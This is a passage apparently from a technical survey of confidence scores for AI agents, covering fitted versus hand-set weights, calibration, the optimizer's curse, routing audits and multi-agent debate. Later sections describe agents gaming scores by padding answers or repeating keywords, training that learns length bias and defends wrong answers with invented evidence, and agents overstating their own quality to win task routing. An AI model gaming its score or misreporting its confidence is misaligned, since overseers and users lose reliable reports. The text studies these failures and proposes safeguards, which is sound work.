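The comparison is also somewhat biased against the fitted score, because QueryProof was already using it as a gate. Answers below the threshold either went to a larger model or never reached the user. Without the gate, the agent returned 41 answers, including two wrong numbers for answerable questions. With the gate, it returned neither of these. But both versions answered the same number of ambiguous and unanswerable questions, so the same score would probably have done better in a comparison on all 41 answers.

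The heuristic's strong result is harder to explain, since it had given most answers the same score on the development data. If it also produced many ties in the test, its AURC depends partly on how the software ordered the tied answers.

The 80 test questions came from only ten templates, so all of these figures are less certain than they look. QueryProof got 24 percentage points more tasks right than a larger model without the rules. When Lee resampled whole templates instead of single questions, the 95% interval for that difference widened from 11–38 points to between −13 and 56. The comparison of the two scores uses fewer than half as many observations.

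Lee also discloses that test questions had influenced the agent's design. Five phrases in its list of synonyms matched all 16 ambiguous test questions and no development or validation questions, so they can only have come from the test set. Lee deleted them before the test but couldn't undo other design choices made after seeing the questions. This leak doesn't obviously favour either score.

### Features that no longer vary

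The heuristic was nearly constant on the development data because of a selection effect. QueryProof checks each query before running it for problems such as unknown columns, then checks the result for problems such as missing filters and impossible values. The heuristic's features recorded what the agent observed during these checks. But answers with unresolved problems were never scored, so the scored answers had nearly identical features. When Lee tried to calibrate the heuristic with isotonic regression, all the scores became the same value.

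The shop could run into the same problem. Suppose a policy page supports 80 of 100 answers from the shop's assistant. Of those 80, 72 are right, compared with only 4 of the other 20. Support has an AUROC of 0.81 when used as a score. Blocking unsupported answers would raise accuracy among the rest from 76% to 90%. But the remaining 80 answers would all have the same value for support, so its AUROC would fall to 0.5 and it couldn't help find the eight errors among them.

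The count of unresolved issues, like valid format, was constant, and no weight can make a constant feature useful. Lee's regression therefore gave the count no weight.

Many wrong answers can pass QueryProof's checks. Among the answers that passed, 14 of 86 (16.3%) were wrong on the development data and 8 of 24 (33.3%) on the validation data. The checks did not seem too strict, since they rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct.

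A developer therefore needs features that still vary among the answers that pass. Lee tried joins and length. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) had more success with a system that retrieves updated facts for a language model and uses a verifier to score each candidate fact. Raising the threshold on the best candidate's score from 0.85 to 0.97 changed no decisions, because the wrong facts also scored above 0.97. A fitted model that looked mainly at the margins between the best candidate and its rivals had an AUROC of 0.956 on a dataset it had not trained on. (This was of little practical use, since choosing the best action for each question would have done no better than a fixed policy.)

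### A fitted score for claims about hospital software

*Every Edge Needs a Quote* (Duran, Tobler and Vallières, 2026) fitted a score to far more labels, including labels for outputs that its fixed rule had rejected. The paper's agents search the web for claims that a hospital uses a product or that two products work together. Each claim needs a quotation from a web page. If the quotation doesn't name both entities in the claim, a language model reads the whole page to decide whether it supports the claim. Ordinary code then looks for structural errors, such as a quotation that isn't on the page. Finally, five separate model calls vote on a list of criteria, such as whether the page presents the hospital as a user of the product.

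The fixed rule keeps a claim only if it passes every earlier check and at least half of the votes on every relevant criterion are yes. Half of the 2,796 claims the rule rejected were correct.

Duran and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to 22 signals recorded during the process: eight vote shares, eleven yes-or-no flags, and three numbers such as the quotation's length. They scored each of 6,428 labeled candidate claims with a model that had not trained on it. The AUROC was 0.887. In the table, precision is the share of kept claims that are correct, and recall is the share of correct claims that are kept.

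| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every candidate | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Fixed rule, final version | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Fixed rule, same run as the fitted score | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Fitted score, strict threshold | 0.94 | about 0.77 |
| Fitted score, lenient threshold | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The final version of the fixed rule benefited from a later rerun of some claims with improved components, but the fitted score did not. On the same run and at the same precision, the fitted score kept about 670 more correct claims than the fixed rule. One likely reason is that the fitted score can accept a claim that narrowly fails one criterion but does well on the others.

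To find out which signals mattered, Duran and colleagues also tried about 600,000 subsets of them and 141,724 small decision trees. The best subset had 13 signals and an F1 of 0.907, while the best five-signal model reached 0.898. They warn that these figures are optimistic, because they used the same data to choose the models and to score them. The results in the table use all 22 signals and involve no such choice. A high F1 is also easy to get here, since keeping every candidate would score 0.86, more than the 0.81 of the fixed rule's final version.

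The labels and the data give other reasons for caution. One language model wrote the labels, another reviewed them and reversed 14%, and a person read only some. "Correct" means that the page states the claim, so the score measures whether the source supports it. The 6,428 candidates contain only 2,349 distinct claims, and one sentence about the health system Sutter Health appears on 179 pages. If the team split the candidates at random, copies of the same claim were in both the training and the test data, which would make the fitted score look somewhat better than it is.

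Most of the fitted models gave the largest weight to the flag for claims about customers. Those claims were correct 85% of the time, compared with 63% for claims about connected products. Duran and colleagues say developers should remove this flag before using the score elsewhere, because it reflects the base rates in their collection rather than evidence for a particular claim. They have not checked the score's calibration.

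### A broader test on single answers

The broadest evidence for fitted weights comes from tests of language models that answer questions without acting as agents. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) combined signals such as token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and stated confidence. They tested four models on short questions, programming problems and long factual answers. In 30 of 32 settings, the best fitted combination had a higher AUROC than the best single signal.

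The gains were often small, at 0.01 to 0.02 on programming problems, but reached almost 0.07 on mathematics. The single signal was a hard baseline to beat because Chauhan and colleagues picked it using the test answers. But there were also four fitted methods to choose from in each setting.

CoCoA, which combines token probabilities and agreement without fitting, was never the best of the scores tested. But the fitted combinations used more signals, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Of the four fitting methods, logistic regression had the best balance of performance and stability across the three kinds of output.

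### A composite for network faults

Henry, Pradhan and Popovic (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures*, tested a hand-weighted composite without fitting an alternative. Their system, PROBE, diagnoses Wi-Fi problems from packet captures, which are recordings of the messages (called frames) between a device and the network. One model drafts three analyses, a model from another company gives a second opinion, and a third model compares all of these with the capture and writes the final diagnosis. The confidence score is

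*C* = 0.75 × (0.40*E* + 0.30*F* + 0.30*V*) + 0.25*A*

where every ingredient runs from 0 to 1:

- *E* is the share of cited frames that exist in the capture, multiplied by the share of evidence items that the model marks as supporting its verdict;
- *F* is the average overlap between the frames that the three drafts treat as decisive;
- *V* is the share of drafts that reach the most common verdict;
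- *A* is agreement with the second opinion, half for the same verdict and half for overlapping frames.

(The paper also prints a version in which *E* makes up 40% of the total instead of 30%.)

A diagnosis with a score of at least 0.70 needs no human review, unless the drafts' majority verdict disagrees with it. But the 103 scores in the test ran from 0.075 to 0.625, so this rule would have sent every capture to a person. Half of *E* depends on how the model marks its own evidence, although Henry and colleagues describe the score as independent of the model's self-assessment. They say their prompt often failed to produce the right marks, which lowered *E*.

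The composite had an AUROC of 0.55 for predicting whether the drafts' majority answer was right and 0.41 for predicting whether the final diagnosis was right. Only four of the 100 final diagnoses were wrong, so the second AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.15, and the composite may be no worse than chance on final diagnoses.

Agreement among the drafts was a poor sign of correctness. Every capture in the test contained a confirmed fault, but for half of them the majority verdict was no fault or not enough evidence. A high score could therefore mean that the drafts had all missed the fault. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) found a similar problem on JEEBench, a hard question set, where a gate let unanimous answers through without verification and 46.2% of those answers were wrong.

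The composite also measures the drafts and the second opinion, but the final diagnosis comes from a model that checks them against the capture. That model corrected most of the errors whether or not the drafts agreed.

Henry and colleagues conclude that a low score indicates a difficult capture, such as one that stops partway through an exchange, rather than a wrong diagnosis. They suggest sending low-scoring captures to experts to collect unusual cases. Their conclusion is plausible, but they had no separate rating of difficulty to compare the score with. A good measure of difficulty should also have predicted errors in the drafts with an AUROC above 0.55.

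Fitted weights might have improved the prediction for the drafts, perhaps by making the weight on agreement smaller or even negative. The final diagnoses had only four errors, which is too few to fit weights usefully.

### Conditions for fitting

Fitting weights takes relatively few graded answers. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests, logistic regression usually stopped improving after 100 to 300 of them, even with as many as 17 signals. Dawes's rule of thumb gives 255 to 340 for 17 signals. Their regression penalized large weights, which probably helped.

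Even so, a bad fitting procedure can do worse than equal weights with that much data. *Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) combined four to six models that detect hesitancy in videos. Searching for the best weights and threshold on 124 videos gave worse results than equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, however many models it combined. With four models, the search gave a weak one 71.7% of the total weight. (The search changed the weights and the threshold together, so either could be to blame.)

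The number of errors matters as well as the number of answers. QueryProof's development data had 14 wrong answers that had passed the checks, which is very few for learning how they differ from correct ones.

The graded answers also have to include the kinds of questions the agent will get in use. Grading more answers to answerable questions would not have fixed QueryProof's fitted score. If the shop fits a score using only ordinary refund requests, the score may be too high when a customer asks about something the policy doesn't mention.

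The grades should also record the outcome that the gate is meant to predict. Passing a question from a small model to a large one helps only if the small model is wrong and the large one is right. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) trained a probe of the small model's hidden state to predict which questions needed escalation. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.733 for a fixed signal. The benchmark had only 72 arithmetic questions, and the result followed several revisions to the method, so the true gain may be smaller.

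Weights can't make up for uninformative features. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) uses a formula with four features to rank the candidate actions at each step of a software agent's run. On 423 steps where some candidates led to success and others didn't, the formula's AUROC was 0.520 with hand-set weights and 0.522 with equal weights. The best single feature, a candidate's similarity to the others, reached 0.558 alone. Dropping a feature that ranked no better than chance alone raised the formula's AUROC to 0.541. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but removing features seems to have mattered more than adjusting their weights.

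Fitted weights also depend on new answers resembling the graded ones used for fitting. QueryProof's fitted score had an ECE of 0.023 on the validation data, where every returned answer was right, and 0.337 on the test data. Chauhan and colleagues had more success fitting a combination of signals on one dataset and using it on another of the same kind, such as a second set of mathematics problems. AUROC fell by at most 0.03, and the transferred combination still beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 settings. They didn't test transfer between different kinds of task.

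A threshold can fail to transfer between tasks even without fitted weights. *Jev-ToM* (2026) applied a cutoff of 0.90 to a model's own probabilities on several benchmarks about what people believe and intend. On two of them, about 47% of the answers met the cutoff, but 1.8% of those answers were wrong on one benchmark and 34.9% on the other. Hand-set weights therefore don't remove the need to grade some answers from each new task.

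Fitting helps most when the developer doesn't know whether a feature counts for or against an answer. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) had models answer ten sub-questions about each case in three yes-or-no tasks, then combined the results either by plain averaging or by logistic regression. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which random scores would get about 0.62 to 0.66.

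| Task | Plain average | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| General yes-or-no questions | 0.844 | 0.857 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.462 | 0.912 |

In the last task, "yes" meant that the sentence did not follow. A "yes" to some sub-questions, such as whether the two sentences shared words, was evidence for "no", so averaging them with the others cancelled out useful information. When Sun and colleagues corrected the directions by hand before averaging, the result improved from 0.51 to 0.82 in one comparison. The poor result therefore came mostly from wrong signs rather than equal weights.

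Even the fitted combination ranked cases better than the model's stated confidence in only 4 of 25 model-task pairs, although it needed ten times as many model calls. When Sun and colleagues refitted its ten weights on ten different splits of the data, only five to seven of them kept the same sign.

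## What happens when the score decides which answer is used

The shop's assistant can answer the same question several times, and the software can show the customer the answer with the highest confidence score. Even if the score was accurate when the assistant answered each question only once, it may not be accurate for answers selected this way.

### Choosing the highest of several scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for decisions in general. In its example, quoted in the wiki article *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate's error averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because choosing the highest tends to select the one with the largest upward error.

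The overestimate grows with the number of options. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives it as *σm*ₙ for *n* equally good options, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two options and 2.07 for 32. If the options differ in quality, the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − *λ*), where *λ* is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from quality. A precise agent is also at a disadvantage. If ten agents have equally good answers and only one scores its answer exactly right, the software picks that agent only when the other nine all score theirs too low, which happens about one time in 500.

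A perfectly calibrated score has the same problem. Suppose the assistant always gets half of the shop's questions right and scores those answers 0.9. It always gets the other, harder half wrong, and scores those answers 0.9 one time in nine and 0 otherwise. If the software takes one answer per question, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. But if it keeps the highest-scoring of eight attempts, a hard question has a 61% chance of producing at least one score of 0.9, and only 62% of the selected answers with that score are right. With 32 attempts, only 51% are right.

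*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in a 9-billion-parameter model that scores other models' answers. Single answers that it scored between 80% and 90% were right 92% of the time, but answers with scores in that range were right only 78% of the time when the software had picked them as the highest-scoring of 32. A threshold that the shop sets using single answers can therefore be much too lenient once the shop starts choosing among several.

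The remedy is to calibrate the score on answers that went through the same selection. Zhuang and colleagues did this for 184 combinations of settings in four kinds of pipeline, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was at most 2.7 percentage points. This corrects the chosen answer's score, but it doesn't show that the software chose well. Picking the highest score is still sensible if all the scores have similar errors, but it works much less well if some agents consistently score themselves higher than others.

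### A modest agent and an inflated one

Suppose the shop asks two agents whether a customer can return an item. The modest agent is right 80% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.70. The inflated agent is right 50% of the time and always gives 0.95. Their errors are independent.

Choosing the answer with the highest confidence always selects the inflated agent's answer. Confidence-weighted voting adds up the confidence behind each answer, so it also selects the inflated agent's answer whenever the two disagree. A plain majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two agents, but a coin toss would at least select the modest agent's answer half the time.

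The last column of this table adds a second modest agent, whose errors are independent of the others'.

| Rule | One modest, one inflated | Two modest, one inflated |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 50% right | 50% right |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 50% | 80% |
| Plain majority, with a coin toss for ties | 65% | 80% |
| Highest confidence after calibration | 80% | 80% |

With three agents, weighted voting recovers because the two modest agents have a combined weight of 1.40. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence doesn't recover, however many modest agents the shop adds.

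Calibration fixes the problem by changing the modest agents' 0.70 to 0.80 and the inflated agent's 0.95 to 0.50. For voting, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the best weights when the agents' accuracies are known. If a question has two possible answers, each agent's weight is the log-odds of its accuracy, so a modest agent gets 1.39 and the inflated agent, which is no better than chance, gets 0.

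In practice the gain from calibration can be small. In ReConcile, a 2024 system in which different models discuss a question, weighting votes by calibrated confidence did slightly better than weighting by raw confidence or not weighting at all, according to *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025). The benefit of weighting also depends on how well confidence tracks correctness. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models with nearly the same accuracy on single answers, and weighted voting gave a much larger improvement for the model whose confidence was a better guide to which answers were right.

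### An audit of confidence routing

Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited a system in which several agents discuss a problem. In each round, every agent privately submits an answer and a stated confidence. The software picks the agent with the highest confidence, and that agent writes a message for the others to read. The audit measured three things separately:

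- routing: how often the software picks a correct answer, compared with other ways of choosing;
- calibration: whether the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers;
- commitment: whether the chosen agent's message contains the answer it submitted privately.

The main test used three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence gave a correct answer 49.7% of the time, compared with 49.0% for choosing at random, 49.6% for a majority vote and 50.1% for a confidence-weighted vote. Even a perfect rule would have been correct only 54.9% of the time. The rules could differ in accuracy on only 1,184 of the 11,122 choices, because the rest did not include both right and wrong answers.

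Jiang and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to predict which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.806, well above the 0.721 for stated confidence, but using it to choose answers worked no better (49.9%). Its strongest feature was the round number, which is the same for every agent in a given round and so can't help choose between them.

They then repeated the audit with biology questions and with Google's Gemma 4 31B.

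| Model and subject | Mean confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | Highest confidence right | Random choice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 79% | 52% | 0.72 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss, biology | 73% | 59% | 0.64 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma, biology | 88% | 49% | 0.54 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 84% | 49% | 0.44 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

In three of the four settings, choosing at random did better than choosing the most confident agent. The gpt-oss biology result is the most instructive, because an AUROC of 0.64 looks usable. That figure mostly compares answers to different questions, whereas the software has to choose between answers to the same one. (The paper gives no error bars for the last three rows, so the smaller differences could be noise. The 11-point gap for Gemma on mathematics is harder to dismiss, since it comes from 14,129 answers.)

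Isotonic regression easily repaired the calibration. On the main test, it reduced ECE from 0.278 to 0.008, and the Brier score fell by about a third, to 0.208. With raw scores, a gate with a threshold of 0.7 accepted 75% of the answers, of which 59% were right. With rescaled scores, the same gate accepted 14%, of which 91% were right.

Rescaling helps much less with routing. If all the agents are copies of one model, the same rescaling applies to each, so the most confident agent stays at the top or ties with others. For Gemma on mathematics, isotonic regression reduced ECE from 0.443 to 0.001 by moving all the scores close to the base rate, but the rescaled scores had an AUROC of only 0.53.

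The commitment results show that a score can also mislead when an agent changes its answer after the score is set. On the main test, the chosen agent's public answer differed from its private one 20.4% of the time, and 62.4% of the changed answers matched nothing in the discussion so far. The changes lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on that test but raised it in the other three settings, by up to 12.2 points. Whether or not a change helps, the score is still for the private answer. The shop could have the same problem if its assistant rated a draft at 0.9 and then rewrote it for the customer.

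### Confidence during a debate

Some systems let agents see one another's confidence, which can change the scores before the software uses them. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks from eight benchmarks, mostly as debates of up to five rounds between three, five or seven open models. From the second round on, each agent could read the others' answers, explanations and confidence scores.

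Average confidence rose by 10.49 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.54 points in those that ended with a right one. By the last round, it was 89.34 in the first group and 93.10 in the second. These averages differ by less than four points, so it would be hard to separate the two groups with a confidence gate.

Confidence rose more in the wrong debates, but it also had more room to rise. Subtracting the gains from the final figures gives starting points of about 79 for the wrong debates and 88 for the others, and confidence in both groups covered roughly half of the distance to 100. The more serious problem is that the gap between the groups shrank from about nine points to four, so the debate removed much of the information the scores contained at the start.

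Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, by 10.56 points in debates that ended correctly and 7.42 in the others. Pitre and colleagues advise against using stated confidence alone to choose an agent or to stop a debate. Debate length was a better sign of whether an answer was correct. Debates that ended in agreement after one round reached the right answer 82.1% of the time, and longer ones 46.4%. Agents probably agree quickly on easy questions, so a long debate may indicate a hard question rather than a bad answer.

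A majority vote isn't a safe alternative. When the majority started out wrong, the final answer was still wrong about two thirds of the time. Larger teams also overruled correct minorities more often, in 17.7% of debates with seven agents compared with 11.4% with three. Extra agents help little if they make the same mistakes. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only as well as 1.1 independent judges, according to Arbuzov's formula.

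An agent's role can also affect how informative its confidence score is. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied debates between a "Constructor", which proposes a mark for a piece of work, and an "Auditor", which checks it. Confidence computed from token probabilities detected serious reasoning failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor but only 0.634 for the Auditor. A model judge decided what counted as a failure, so some of the difference could come from the judge.

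### Combining scores on a common scale

Supporters of confidence scores can reply that these systems compare raw numbers that aren't comparable. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) calibrates each agent's scores against graded answers before combining them. In its experiments, two agents answer a question separately, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The main method, confidence-gated fusion, then has two steps.

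The software first chooses between each agent's two answers, keeping the later one only if the log-odds of the agent's confidence rose by more than a threshold fitted to graded answers. This stops an agent from abandoning a good answer just because the other agent disagreed.

It then combines the two remaining confidences. If the agents agree, it adds their log-odds. If they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the smaller log-odds from the larger. For confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, the combined confidence is 0.90 if the agents agree and 0.63 if they disagree.

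These values are right only if the two agents provide independent evidence, which is unlikely after they have read each other's reasoning. The software therefore multiplies the combined log-odds by a discount *w*, also fitted to graded answers. In 118 of 120 settings, the best value of *w* was below 1, and the median was 0.65. At that median, the 0.90 becomes 0.81 and the 0.63 becomes 0.59.

Elahi and colleagues tested this method and a variant in which a much more confident agent tries to persuade the other. They compared each with a single agent, an ordinary debate, and a debate held only when the agents disagree. They made these comparisons using confidence from token probabilities and again using stated confidence, for a total of twelve comparisons, each covering 30 combinations of benchmark and model pair.

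The new methods ranked answers significantly better in all twelve comparisons, as measured by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (1 minus the AURC). After a final rescaling of every system's scores, the new methods also had a significantly better Brier score in eleven of the twelve. The gains were modest, with a median ranking gain of 2.2 to 2.4 points over the debate held only when there was disagreement.

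The methods helped accuracy less. Their average change in F1 on each benchmark, compared with the best single agent, ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 3.4. Ordinary debate lost 3 to 8 points on four of the five benchmarks. On the fifth, a set of college-level exam questions, it gained 4.4 points and beat the new methods.

These results show that, when scores are comparable, using both agents' evidence works better than reporting one agent's confidence. They don't measure how much the common scale contributed, because the comparison systems also had calibrated scores. The tests covered only two agents and one exchange. Fitting each new pair of agents also requires graded answers.

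### When agents gain from a high score

So far the agents have not been trained or selected for high scores. If a developer trains an agent to maximize a composite score, or keeps whichever prompt gets the highest average score, the features that are easiest to raise will rise first, whether or not the answers improve.

EverydayGPT's formula releases any answer of 35 words or more, so an agent can get a wrong ten-word answer released by adding 25 words of pleasantries. Repeating the question's keywords can add up to 0.40 to the score. In a formula that counts references, extra citations also raise the score.

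Reward models provide the best evidence of how strongly training exploits such features. A reward model is fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, and developers train a language model to get high scores from it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between reward and answer length in several reward models. Longer answers are sometimes better, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 in which reward rose with length regardless of quality.

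Language models trained on such rewards write longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on one benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward adjusted for length raised the model's score on the benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average at 1,178 tokens, so the extra words were mostly padding.

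References can also become padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a study in which models learned during training to defend wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence. People approved of the answers more often, although the answers were hardly more correct.

Capping one feature may shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another. Two methods of removing the length bias also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences overall, and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. If the shop caps the length term in its formula, extra citations and keywords can still raise an answer's score.

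Fitting the weights doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the score, since reward models are also fitted and have the same problem. The weights are based on answers produced before any training against the score. Once that training changes the answers, length may no longer predict correctness the way it did in the graded sample.

A system can also assign tasks based on how good each agent reports itself to be. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Three of them overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their reported scores above all the others. Sending each task to the agent with the highest reported score gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

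Prakash calls this the "Provenance Paradox", but the result depends heavily on the settings. Choosing by claimed quality was worse than choosing at random in only ten of 36 combinations of team size, share of dishonest agents and degree of exaggeration. In most of those ten, at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount.

A small test with real models gave a similar result. Prakash used Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a version of Haiku limited to one or two sentences, and assigned the limited version the highest claimed quality. On ten tasks, choosing by claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random scored 9.30. Always choosing Sonnet also scored 9.30, so the tasks hardly distinguished the better models. Sonnet also judged the answers, including its own.

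Prakash set the claims by hand in both tests, so the tests show how exaggeration affects routing but not how often agents exaggerate. Prakash proposes labeling each quality claim by its origin, such as the agent itself, measured performance or an outside benchmark, so that the software can ignore the agent's own claims. An earlier paper by Prakash, *LDP* (2026), gives another reason for caution. When agents combined one another's work, accurate confidence information did not significantly improve the results, and noisy information made them worse.

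### A confidence field that contained no information

A field's name can suggest more than its formula supports. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) tested a system for deciding which claims to admit to a knowledge base, using 20,000 claims extracted from physics textbooks. Raja deliberately corrupted some of the claims, for example by changing a digit or dropping a "not". For comparison, Raja included a gate that used a field called "model_confidence".

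The software, not a model, produced that confidence by checking whether the claim contained a formula character and adding a number from a hash, a function that turns any text into a fixed but effectively arbitrary value. It computed the score before Raja corrupted the claims and never updated it, so the score could not reflect the corruption.

The gate performed at chance because confidence was almost unrelated to whether a claim was corrupted. Corrupted claims had a mean confidence of 0.853 and clean ones 0.848, and the correlation between confidence and corruption was 0.04. When the gate released only the most confident 20% of claims, 15.1% of them were corrupted, compared with 16.1% when it released 90%.

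Raja calls this "a floor, not a finding" and draws no conclusion about the confidence that real models state. The result is still a useful warning for a developer who inherits a system with such a field. The field's values look normal, and the developer could discover that they carry no information only by reading the code or comparing them with graded outcomes.

### Safeguards

Neither the agent nor the scoring software should have access to the grades used to check a score. Raja kept the list of corrupted claims in a separate module, and an automatic test fails if any grading or routing code imports it. Pitre and colleagues hid the tests and reference solutions from their coding agents until the final evaluation. The shop could keep its record of reversed refunds in a system that the assistant can't read or change.

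People should also grade a random sample of the answers that the gate accepts. Otherwise, reviewers won't see the wrong answers that padding gets past the gate. But a simple random sample can miss rare sources of error. Raja's system graded the programs that handled each claim by auditing their output. It caught one that corrupted 15% of its claims, but never graded another that corrupted 18%, because the audit sample included too few of that program's claims. If a source supplies 1% of the shop's accepted answers, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of including none of them. The shop should count the graded answers from each source and grade more from any source that has few.

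The developer should recheck calibration after changing the model, the prompt, the number of attempts or the rule for choosing between them. Raja's framework discards a model's grade whenever its version changes. It also requires regular retesting of models hosted by outside companies, which can change a model without changing its version number. If the developer uses the score to choose between agents, Jiang and colleagues' results suggest comparing those choices with random ones on the same questions.

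The same overestimation occurs when test results decide which version of an agent to keep. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a system that keeps any change that seems to help. Suppose a change lowers accuracy by one point, and the test has a standard error of one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the test will overstate its effect by an average of 1.53 points. Retesting the chosen version on new questions gives an estimate without that bias.
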